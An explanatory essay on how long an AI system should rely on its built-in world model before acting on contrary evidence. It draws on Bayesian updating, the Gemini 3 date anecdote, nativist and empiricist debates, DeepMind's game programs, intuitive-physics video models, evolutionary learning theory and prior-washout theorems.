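# How long an AI should trust its built-in world model before overriding it

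## What is a built-in world model, and what does it mean to override it?

A built-in world model is what an AI system uses to make predictions before it has gathered any evidence from its current task. It can be a set of rules written by a designer, a simulator, or a neural network trained beforehand on other data. Such a model spares the system from learning everything by trial and error. Eventually, an observation conflicts with the model, and the system or its designers must decide which to act on. Overriding the model means acting on the evidence instead. This decision arises in different forms in statistics, robotics, language-model research and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward).

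In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had a day's early access to Google's language model Gemini 3. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes how Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025 and it replied that it was still 2024. He showed it news articles, images and Google search results, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the pictures. Then he noticed that he had left the model's search tool switched off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines, found that they were true and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong."

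This is one person's account of one conversation, and Karpathy himself suspected that he had an early version with a stale system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation), according to his thread as quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. The age of the model's knowledge is easier to document. Google (2026) gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off of Gemini 3 Pro, and *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model on 18 November 2025, so its knowledge was already about ten months out of date at launch.

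### Three kinds of built-in model

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. The paper defines the term broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This section also includes hand-written models, because what matters for trust is that the model came before the evidence, and it matters little whether it was learned.

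A hand-written model can be very small. It may state only that a wheeled robot's command "move right" works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A simulator is larger, such as the physics program in which a legged robot practises walking before it walks on a real floor. Gemini 3 is an example of a pretrained network. The text it learned from made 2024 the most likely answer for the current year, without anyone writing that down as a fact.

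A capable agent can have expectations about the world that go out of date even if it only maps situations to actions and has no separate component for prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent's success rate on a wide enough range of multi-step goals stays within a fixed fraction of the best achievable, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The reconstruction improves as the agent fails less or masters longer sequences of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes may contain no information about those probabilities. Their main proof assumed a deterministic agent that sees the full state of its world; Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial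 Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions.

### Bayes' rule, and the suspicion of forgery

Why did search convince Gemini 3 when screenshots of search results had not? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, offers one way to understand it. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiply the two for each hypothesis, divide by the total over all hypotheses, and the result is the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

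P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

In a hypothetical example, an agent assigns a prior of 99% to the year being 2024 and 1% to it being 2025. It then sees a convincing news article dated November 2025. The chance of seeing such an article is 50% if the year is 2025 and 0.01% if it is 2024. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.005 for 2025 and 0.000099 for 2024, so the probability that the year is 2025 rises from 1% to 98%.

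Suppose the agent also considers that the user may be showing it forgeries. Its 99% for 2024 then splits into 90% for 2024 with an honest user and 9% for 2024 with a forger. The agent is just as likely to see the article if the user is a forger as it is if the year really is 2025.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the article | After the article | Chance of the search result | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
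| 2024, honest user | 90% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.01% | under 0.1% |
| 2024, user shows forgeries | 9% | 50% | 90% | 1% | 15% |
| 2025 | 1% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 85% |

The same article now mostly raises the probability of forgery. Even a hundred more articles would change almost nothing, because each is equally likely whether they are forged or the year is 2025, so the odds stay at nine to one in favor of forgery. A user would find it much harder to tamper with the agent's own search tool, so one search raises the probability that the year is 2025 to 85%.

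The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed the same effect in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, using the supposed telepathic powers of a Mrs Stewart. Someone who starts out thinking trickery is more likely than telepathy will take more astonishing results as stronger evidence of trickery. This arithmetic reproduces the pattern that Karpathy described, although Gemini 3 does not carry it out explicitly. The same reasoning complicates any rule like "override the model after so many contrary observations", because even many observations count for little if a rival explanation predicts all of them.

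### How far apart two sets of predictions are

Deciding when to override also requires measuring how wrong the model is, and two measures are common. Suppose the designer's rule gives "move right" a 90% chance of working, but on the actual floor it works 70% of the time.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), and here it is 0.2.

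Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with one distribution when another is true. Here the loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 per attempt. The losses add up over independent attempts, so if the command works in 14 of 20 attempts, that record is about 22 times as likely under the 70% figure as under the 90% figure.

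The measures differ sharply when a model assigns zero probability to something that can happen. If the designer had written that the command never fails, the total variation distance would be only 0.3, but the KL divergence would be infinite, because the rule would give zero probability to failures that do occur.

### What a limit on trust counts

The trust horizon is the point after which the built-in model no longer determines the AI's decisions. People measure it in three units that are easy to confuse.

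One way to measure how long an AI trusts its built-in model is to count the observations it receives. A designer can give the built-in 90% success rate a prior weight of 20, so it counts as much as 20 real attempts. If the robot then succeeds in 14 of its first 20 attempts, or 70%, its estimate is 80%, halfway between the built-in rate and the observed rate. After that, the observed rate has more weight than the built-in one.

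"How long" can also mean the number of steps predicted ahead. A planner often uses a model to produce a rollout, a sequence of future states in which each prediction feeds the next. If every step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 50-step rollout has only about a 61% chance of being free of errors. The planner may therefore trust the model for five steps but not for fifty, even if it receives no new observations in between.

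The remaining unit is time since the model was made. In the talk summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a Gemini software developer says language models are usually released six to twelve months after their data is frozen, so Gemini 3's ten months were not unusual. The talk was about one consequence of this gap, Gemini's trouble writing correct code for Google's own newer programming tools.

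A limit in one unit, such as how far ahead a model predicts, can't be converted into a limit in another, such as how old the model is. The equations of atmospheric physics hardly age, but a forecast made with them gets less accurate with each additional day it covers. A list of government ministers involves no step-by-step prediction, but it can be wrong the morning after an election. In any unit, a limit may be based on something measurable, such as an error rate or a known rate of change, or a designer may have chosen it arbitrarily.

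### Degrees of override

An agent can override its model without discarding it. The mildest form is reweighting, in which the agent keeps all its hypotheses and shifts probability among them. Bayes' rule does only this. Correcting goes further by changing the model itself while keeping most of it. For example, engineers can measure the friction of the real floor and enter it in the simulator, or train a small network to predict the simulator's remaining error.

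Replacing the model means dropping it for one fitted to the new data, which requires enough data to fit one. If there isn't enough, the agent can switch to a fallback, a simpler policy or controller that does not depend on the distrusted model. For example, a robot whose predictions keep failing might slow down and steer by its touch sensors, or stop and wait for a person.

Any of these can be partial. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a February 2026 post, reports what happened when Gemini 3 Pro, with search available, was asked who leads the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its visible reasoning described the news items behind that answer as looking like "alternate reality or satire". The answer followed the evidence, so this is an override by the definition used here, but only a partial one.

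van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a similar split. They gave a small language model a system prompt stating the current year and tried 351 different years. Asked for the year, the model gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time. They also had it continue phrases such as "In 1988 there", where a choice between "was" and "will" implies a present date. The implied date matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases. Directly editing the model's weights could move the implied year, but then the stated year barely changed. Correcting what a network reports about the world evidently does not correct everything it has learned that depends on the same fact.

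### A truth with a low prior and a truth with none

Writers use "misspecification" for two different faults, and how far evidence can help depends on which one is present.

An agent with a misspecified prior considers the true hypothesis but gives it the wrong probability. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) formalises this by changing the hypotheses' probabilities but not their predictions. Suppose the robot considers two success rates for "move right", 90% with a prior of 99.9% and 70% with a prior of 0.1%, and the truth is 70%. Each attempt shifts the natural log odds towards 70% by 0.154 on average, so the bad prior delays the robot by about 45 attempts before the two rates become equally probable. Gemini 3's error about the date looks like a misspecified prior, since the model could represent the year 2025 and accepted it after one search.

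With a misspecified model, the truth is not among the candidates. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses the term only for this case, while *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) also applies it to faults in the prior. Suppose the robot considers only success rates of 90% and 50%, equally likely at the start, while the true rate is still 70%. Both candidates are 0.2 from the truth in total variation, but 50% is closer in KL divergence, at 0.082 against 0.154. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior settles on whichever candidate has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. After 70 successes in 100 attempts, the odds are about 1,260 to one in favour of 50%, and more data will only make the robot more confident in that wrong answer.

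*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, discusses realizability, the assumption that an agent's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Game theorists say such a prior has a "grain of truth". The assumption is hard to defend for an agent that is part of the world it models, because the agent would have to hold a complete description of something larger than itself. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore lists the absence of the real world from the agent's hypotheses as one of the field's basic problems.

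The agent's own reasoning doesn't reveal the gap either. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that a Bayesian agent's beliefs stay within the range of its prior. If the truth lies outside that range, the agent still expects to converge on the truth, and it assigns zero probability to the data that would lead it to fail.

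## How much knowledge should be built in, and how much left to learning?

When a built-in model leaves out the truth, more data can make an agent surer of a wrong answer. This risk is a reason to build in less, but an agent with no expectations at all can't learn, because many rules fit any finite set of observations. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. An agent that considers only straight lines predicts 10 next. If it also allows fourth-degree polynomials, it can fit the same four numbers perfectly and then predict 42, or anything else. Because all these curves fit the data equally well, the agent's preference for simple ones has to come from another source.

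Nativists and empiricists disagree about how much knowledge to build in, and what kind. Nativists think minds, and machines meant to match them, need substantial innate structure, while empiricists think general learning methods are sufficient given enough experience.

### The nativist case

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four variables:

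cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for inborn algorithms, r for the formats in which a mind can represent things, k for inborn knowledge and e for experience. In a pure blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero, with perhaps a single rule for adjusting connections after a reward. Marcus proposed ten things that an AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality, and the difference between a kind of thing and one example of it. In a 2017 debate Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

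Part of the list comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose theory of core knowledge holds that infants begin with a few specialised systems for understanding the world. In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke counts at least six, which deal with objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social engagement, approximate number, the geometry of places, and the geometry of shapes. She doubts that there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to work out which to use.

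Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which infants watch two matched scenes, one of them physically impossible. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible one, for example when an object behind a screen seems to have vanished, and psychologists treat the longer look as surprise. Babies under a year old show this effect, but they have already had months to learn. Cross-fostering gives cleaner evidence. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and Zador cites experiments in which pups raised by mothers of another species still dug burrows like their biological parents'.

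Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. A colt walks within hours, and a spider can hunt from birth. But the genome is too small to list the connections in a human brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and picking out one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 quadrillion bits. The genome's 3 billion letters hold at most 6 billion bits, about 600,000 times too few, so it has room only for compact wiring rules. A rat pup, for example, is born with the ability to make mental maps but has to learn each map, beginning the first time it explores outside the nest.

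This version of nativism leaves a lot of room for learning. An inborn ability to make maps doesn't specify where the food is, so observations rarely contradict it directly, though it can still limit what the animal can learn. Observations more often contradict built-in content, such as an inborn expectation that food grows in one particular place.

### The case for learning

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programming in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on search and learning overtook this approach as computing got cheaper. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.

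Sutton advises building in only methods for discovering things. He would leave out space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, among other things, which covers much of Marcus's and Spelke's lists. His evidence is a handful of well-known successes, though, and one of them also supports building in some knowledge. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image. Their designers therefore built in an assumption about space.

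In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to models trained on human writing. An agent that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might use Newtonian mechanics. Neither could get further without testing its ideas on the world. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to act over long periods and never stop correcting their world models when predictions fail. Their own example, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, still started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs before it generated 100 million more.

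### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Four of DeepMind's game-playing programs offer a rough test of both views, because DeepMind removed built-in knowledge in stages. All four use neural networks to judge positions and Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead. The search tries many sequences of moves and spends more effort on the promising ones.

The original AlphaGo learned to imitate expert players from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its programmers also gave it hand-made descriptions of each position, such as how many empty points adjoined a group of stones. The Elo ratings in the table measure playing strength, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one.

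| Program | What DeepMind removed | What stayed built in | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Nothing yet | Human games, hand-made features, rules, tree search, convolution | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1; 3,739 Elo |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made features | Rules, board symmetries, tree search, convolution | Beat that AlphaGo 100–0 after three days' training; 5,185 Elo after forty |
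| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetries | Rules, board layout, tree search, convolution | Won 60 of 100 games against a three-day AlphaGo Zero; beat leading chess and shogi programs |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules used in the search | Legal moves in the current position, board layout, tree search, convolution | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi; slightly better at Go |

DeepMind's programs never got weaker when it took knowledge out, but it changed other things too. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, reports that a deeper network with shortcut connections between its layers added about 600 Elo points. Merging the network that chose moves with the one that judged positions added about 600 more. For a fairer test of human data, DeepMind also trained the new network design on human games. This version predicted human moves better than the self-taught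 program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Marcus objected to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa". The programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. He also thought DeepMind would probably do worse if it built in less. MuZero tested that prediction for one of these components, the rules.

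MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the board into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state, along with any reward. The third estimates from a hidden state which moves are good and who will win. MuZero searches ahead using only hidden states. It is trained only to predict rewards, moves and results correctly, so a hidden state need not resemble a board.

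MuZero matched AlphaZero without using the rules of the game in its search. The same algorithm also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari video games, although Marcus had expected a system that played both board games and video games to need more innate machinery than one that played only one kind. Marcus had counted a game's rules among the built-in representations, which he called r, so DeepMind had reduced r. It had not reduced a, the built-in algorithms, because MuZero kept the tree search and used it on Atari games too, which DeepMind's earlier Atari system had played without tree search.

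Board games are also about as favourable to learning as a problem can be. A program can easily play millions of games against itself, with an exact implementation of the rules to check its moves and determine the result. MuZero planned without access to the rules, but its games gave it unlimited correct evidence about them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind did not move from closed, simulated problems to open-ended real ones.

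### Learning physics from video

Knowledge of objects and their motions is the first system on Spelke's list, and a network can be tested on it much as an infant can. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a Meta network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. An encoder turns the video into a more abstract description, and a predictor fills in the description of the missing part rather than its pixels. The researchers had V-JEPA predict what came next in two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and used the prediction error as a measure of surprise.

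V-JEPA had the larger error on the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. A smaller version stayed above 70% on IntPhys after training on only 128 hours of distinct video, though it replayed that video until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge need not be hard-wired. Their results on particular kinds of physics are more mixed, and the version they analysed in detail showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that one object can't pass through another. Garrido and colleagues also chose, for each network, the number of earlier frames that gave its best score, which makes the headline figures somewhat optimistic.

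Scores fell sharply on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test with more complex scenes, moving cameras and changing shadows. It shares several authors with the V-JEPA study. Most models scored about 50%, while people were nearly perfect. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether models were being trained on the wrong kind of video. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50%, against 96% for people. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner may need to act on the world and see the results, as children do.

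A model can also get these tests right for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the prediction error is higher where the physical violation happens. On 150 pairs of videos, one small V-JEPA model got 66 right when the error was measured over the whole picture, but 19 of those were wrong when it was measured at the violation. Some of this is probably noise, since 66 out of 150 is below chance. But measuring at the violation also lowered a different model's score on tests of continuous motion from about 80% to 54%, while it raised a much larger model's score from about 68% to 73%.

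A more informative comparison holds the data fixed and changes what the designers build in. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of children's head-camera video. The network saw all of one frame but only a tenth of the frame a fraction of a second later, so it had to get the appearance of things from the earlier frame and their motion from a few patches of the later one. When the researchers hid equal shares of both frames instead, performance dropped substantially.

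The network scored close to 100% on most parts of a test in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, while V-JEPA 2, retrained on the same children's videos, did not. The test left out object permanence, which needs a memory longer than two frames. The researchers did not give the network a concept of an object. To find one, they shift a small patch of the picture and see which other patches the network predicts will move with it. They built in this procedure and the way of hiding frames, and the network learned the rest. Aw and colleagues call this "architectural nativism". It is close to Zador's compact inborn scaffold and far from a list of built-in facts about objects.

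### Soft priors and fixed rules

A designer who wants to build in content can choose how firmly to do it. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), found a way to put a prior into a network without fixing it. They began with a Bayesian model that favours some kinds of grammar over others, and drew many artificial languages from its prior. They trained a network on one language after another, adjusting its starting weights so that it could learn each new language from a few examples. The network learned new artificial languages about as quickly as the Bayesian model did. It could also train on millions of words of English, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian model. Because the prior is only a set of starting weights, ordinary training can override it.

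A rule that training can't override makes more sense when the data misleads in a known way. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling, so the drugs and falling pressure appear together in hospital records. A model may learn from this that the drugs cause the fall, and training on more records of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, gave a model of intensive-care patients 70 rules about which way 28 drugs move particular vital signs. They left the size of each effect for the model to learn. The model makes every prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with those doses set to zero, and the difference is its estimate of what the drugs did. If the rules give a direction s for a vital sign (+1 for up,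 −1 for down) and the estimated effect is y, the model replaces y with

s × max(s × y, 0)

If the model estimates that a vasopressor raises blood pressure by 5 units, the estimate doesn't change, but an estimated fall of 5 units becomes zero.

The rules made no difference to accuracy on patients like those in the training data, but they helped when the test patients differed in age, disease, era or the amount of medication they received. Across five such changes, the error was 8–12% lower than the best outside competitor's. Xu and colleagues then altered the rules. The table gives each version's skill on unfamiliar patients, which is the fraction by which it reduces the error of assuming that nothing will change.

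| Rules given to the model | Skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.053 |
| All 70 | 0.198 |
| Half of them | 0.152 |
| All 70, a quarter reversed | 0.121 |
| All 70, half reversed | 0.024 |
| All 70, all reversed | −0.058 |
| Directions estimated from the records | 0.005 |

A straight line between the figures for a quarter and a half puts the break-even point at a little over 40%, so the rules could contain many mistakes and still be better than having no rules. The directions the researchers estimated from the records agreed with pharmacology only 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

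This is strong evidence against leaving everything to recorded data, but it doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, who want agents to learn from the effects of their own actions. An agent that could set doses at random would soon learn what a vasopressor does. No hospital would allow that, so the knowledge has to come from earlier experiments in pharmacology. The drawback of the fixed rules is that if one of the 70 is wrong, no amount of patient data will correct it.

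### How evolution divides the work

Natural selection also shapes how much of an animal's behaviour is inborn and how much is learned. Zador compares a species born with 98% of its adult ability with one born with 50% that needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally capable, the first species wins, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. The slower species can win only if learning eventually makes its adults more capable, as it may when conditions change within a single lifetime.

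Whether change favours learning depends on what changes, as the biologist David Stephens showed in *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991). An inborn preference does well when the same action is best in generation after generation, while learning does well when an individual's own experience is a reliable guide to the best action. Learning is useless if conditions change so fast that yesterday's experience is no help today.

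In a simplified version of the argument, an animal must choose between actions A and B, and A is better in a fraction p of generations. The animal has one relevant experience, which points to the better action with probability r. Always choosing A is right with probability p, so following the experience is better only when r is greater than p. If A is better in 90% of generations and experience is 70% reliable, learning does harm even if it takes no time or energy.

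Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. If p is the prior probability that A is better, then after one experience that points to B, the odds in favour of B are (1 − p) × r to p × (1 − r), which is better than even only if r is greater than p. Each further independent experience multiplies the odds again. With a prior of 95% and experiences that are 70% reliable, the animal should switch to B once it has had four more experiences pointing to B than to A. This trust horizon is counted in observations and follows from two measurable rates.

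Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory on fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). In each of 30 generations, the flies first encountered two flavours of egg-laying surface, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then chose between the same flavours without the quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid on only one of them. By choosing which eggs to keep, the researchers controlled how reliably the quinine had marked the wrong flavour and how often the right flavour changed between generations. Learning improved in populations where experience was reliable and the right flavour kept changing. Selection worked against learning where the right flavour was stable and experience was less reliable.

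### Why openness to evidence closes

Many species that learn have sensitive periods, when experience shapes their development more than it does at other times. In *The evolution of sensitive periods in a model of incremental development* (2016), Karthik Panchanathan and Willem Frankenhuis calculated when such periods would evolve. In their model, a young organism lives in one of two environments and doesn't know which. At each step it gets a free but imperfect cue and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. Then it either waits or adapts a little further to one of the environments, which it can't undo.

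As the organism becomes more certain of its estimate, each new cue changes the estimate less. Suppose each cue is 70% reliable and the two environments start out equally likely. The first cue moves the estimate from 50% to 70%. After five cues in a row for the same environment, the estimate is 98.6%, and a contrary cue, though just as reliable, lowers it only to 96.7%.

In the model, sensitive periods usually resulted from experience, or from experience and age together, and rarely from age alone. Organisms that happened to get consistent cues lost their flexibility sooner than others. Some kept adapting to one environment even after the evidence had begun to favour the other, which can benefit an organism that has already spent most of its development adapting to the first.

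### From animals to designed systems

A designer can use these models to compare two rates: how often the built-in answer is right across the settings where the system will work, and how often the system's own observations point to the right answer. The models also suggest that a system should become less ready to change its answer as consistent evidence builds up, rather than at a set age.

They are a poorer guide to the amount a designer should build in. Natural selection acts on vast numbers of lives and can continue despite many failures, whereas a company may release one model to all its users at once. Designers seldom have a record of thousands of past generations from which to estimate p. Comparing r with p also leaves out the harm caused by mistakes made while learning. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which may do better with a few inborn skills than with a flexible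 brain that has to learn from life-threatening experiences.

Some of the constraints on animals don't apply to software. An organism can't restart its development, but engineers can retrain a network from a saved copy, so they have less reason to persist with an early commitment. They can also copy every weight of a trained network into its successor, while an animal can pass on only what fits in its genome. Zador suggests that the genome's small size may be an advantage because it favours general rules over details, but this is a conjecture about brains, and engineers can't infer from it how large a built-in model should be.

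Both biological models also assume that the right answer is one of two possibilities the animal starts with, either two actions or two environments, and that enough reliable evidence will show which. Neither model covers an animal whose environment is a third kind that it cannot represent.

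## How quickly should evidence outweigh a model that is roughly right?

Many built-in models can represent the truth but start with somewhat inaccurate values. The designers of a legged robot might set a floor's coefficient of friction to 0.60 when it is actually 0.50. The robot can estimate friction from how its feet slip, but each measurement is noisy, so it needs a rule for how far to adjust its estimate after each one.

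### What a prior is worth in observations

Suppose the designers describe their uncertainty with a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on the built-in value m, with variance τ². Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ², so the average ȳ of n measurements has variance σ²/n. Bayes' rule then weights each source by one divided by its variance:

estimate = (m/τ² + n × ȳ/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

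Multiplying top and bottom by σ², and writing n₀ for σ²/τ², gives

estimate = (n₀ × m + n × ȳ) / (n₀ + n)

The built-in value has the same effect as n₀ extra measurements that all equal m. The number n₀ is its prior weight. After n real measurements, the built-in value's share of the estimate is n₀/(n₀ + n).

If the designers' standard deviation is 0.05 and a single measurement's is 0.2, n₀ is 0.04/0.0025, or 16. The built-in value and the data have equal shares after 16 measurements, and the built-in share falls to a tenth after 144. If the measurements average 0.50, the estimate is 0.55 after 16 and 0.51 after 144.

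*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) lists similar counts for other kinds of data. For a success rate, the usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and it is worth a + b attempts. A designer who wants to give a 90% success rate the weight of 20 attempts can use a = 18 and b = 2, as if the robot had already succeeded 18 times and failed twice.

It is harder to tell how many observations a prior is worth when a model has many linked quantities. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) studies networks of correlated variables, where a prior based on 100 cases is not necessarily worth 100 observations, because what it contributes about one link depends on all the others.

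### When the built-in value is off by a given amount

The weight of 16 depends on τ, which is how far off the designers expect to be. Let the actual error be δ. Using the built-in value alone gives a squared error of δ², however many measurements arrive. Using the average alone gives an expected squared error of σ²/n. The built-in value is therefore the better of the two only while

n < σ²/δ²

With δ = 0.1, as on the floor above, that is 0.04/0.01, or 4 measurements.

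A blend can do better than either. If the built-in value gets a share w, the expected squared error is

w² × δ² + (1 − w)² × σ²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best share:

w = (σ²/δ²) / (σ²/δ² + n)

This is the earlier formula with σ²/δ² in place of n₀. The best blend counts the built-in value as 4 observations, which is also the switching point. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each method when δ is 0.1.

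| Measurements | Built-in value alone | Average alone | Blend with weight 16 | Blend with weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| 36 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.032 |

The designers' weight of 16 helps at first, but from the ninth measurement onward, the robot would do better to ignore the built-in value. After 16 measurements, its blend of the built-in value and the data is only as accurate as about 13 measurements alone, so the prior has lost it the equivalent of about three measurements. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, criticize most measures of a prior's sample size for treating every prior as beneficial. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, distinguish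 the amount of information in a prior from its effect, which depends on the data and can vary widely.

The error δ thus determines the trust horizon, counted in observations. An error of 0.02 would justify giving the built-in value the weight of 100 observations, while an error of 0.2 would justify the weight of one. But the robot doesn't know δ. If it knew both the size and the direction of the error, it could just correct the built-in value.

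The AI also can't learn δ in time from the same measurements. It can estimate δ as the gap between their average and the built-in value, but this estimate has a standard error of σ/√n, which equals δ after σ²/δ² measurements. The gap is then typically about one standard error, and a gap at least that large would turn up about a third of the time even if the built-in value were perfect.

The information has to come from elsewhere, and a designer can supply it through τ. If engineers have checked their friction values on many floors and found a root-mean-square error of 0.05, a weight of 16 minimises the average squared error across floors of that kind. If they guessed the 0.05 instead of measuring it, the weight is also a guess.

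### Priors that wash out eventually

A common reply is that the choice of prior hardly matters, because enough data will overwhelm it. Two theorems support this, under conditions.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two agents with different priors who see the same endless stream of data will come to agree in their predictions, provided that every event to which the first agent gives positive probability also has positive probability for the second. This condition, called absolute continuity, also applies to events that involve the whole infinite future. When it holds, the first agent assigns probability 1 to the total variation distance between their predictions of that future shrinking to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents expect to agree.

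QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with a proof and simulations, tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far. Under the condition, the ratio settles at a positive, finite value. New data then barely changes the ratio, so the agents' predictions must be nearly the same.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition is essentially necessary. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that the figure is 75%, no number of tosses will make them agree. Agents who do agree may still be wrong. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, on the usual Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs.

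To get from agreement to truth, one can treat the true process as the first agent. But the condition then fails for a prior spread smoothly over all possible biases of a coin, because that prior gives zero probability to any exact value, such as 65%. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers this case. In its standard form, it assumes independent observations and a model that contains the truth and depends smoothly on a fixed number of parameters. The data must be able to distinguish the true parameter values from others, and the prior must have a continuous, positive density around the true values. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the values that make the data most probable, and the prior does not affect the limit.

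In the friction estimate, the built-in value pulls the result away from the average by n₀ × (m − ȳ)/(n₀ + n), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The remaining uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the pull eventually becomes negligible beside it. In a model with infinitely many parameters, however, the posterior can settle on a wrong value even when the prior covers the right one, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986.

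Neither theorem specifies how long convergence takes. QuantEcon simulated a coin with a 65% chance of heads and two agents, each with a prior worth nine tosses. One expected heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differed by only about one percentage point, but the total variation distance between their predictions of the whole future had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. In 80 further simulations, with the coin's bias drawn from the first agent's prior, the distance averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. It fell most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, which the second agent had thought extremely unlikely.

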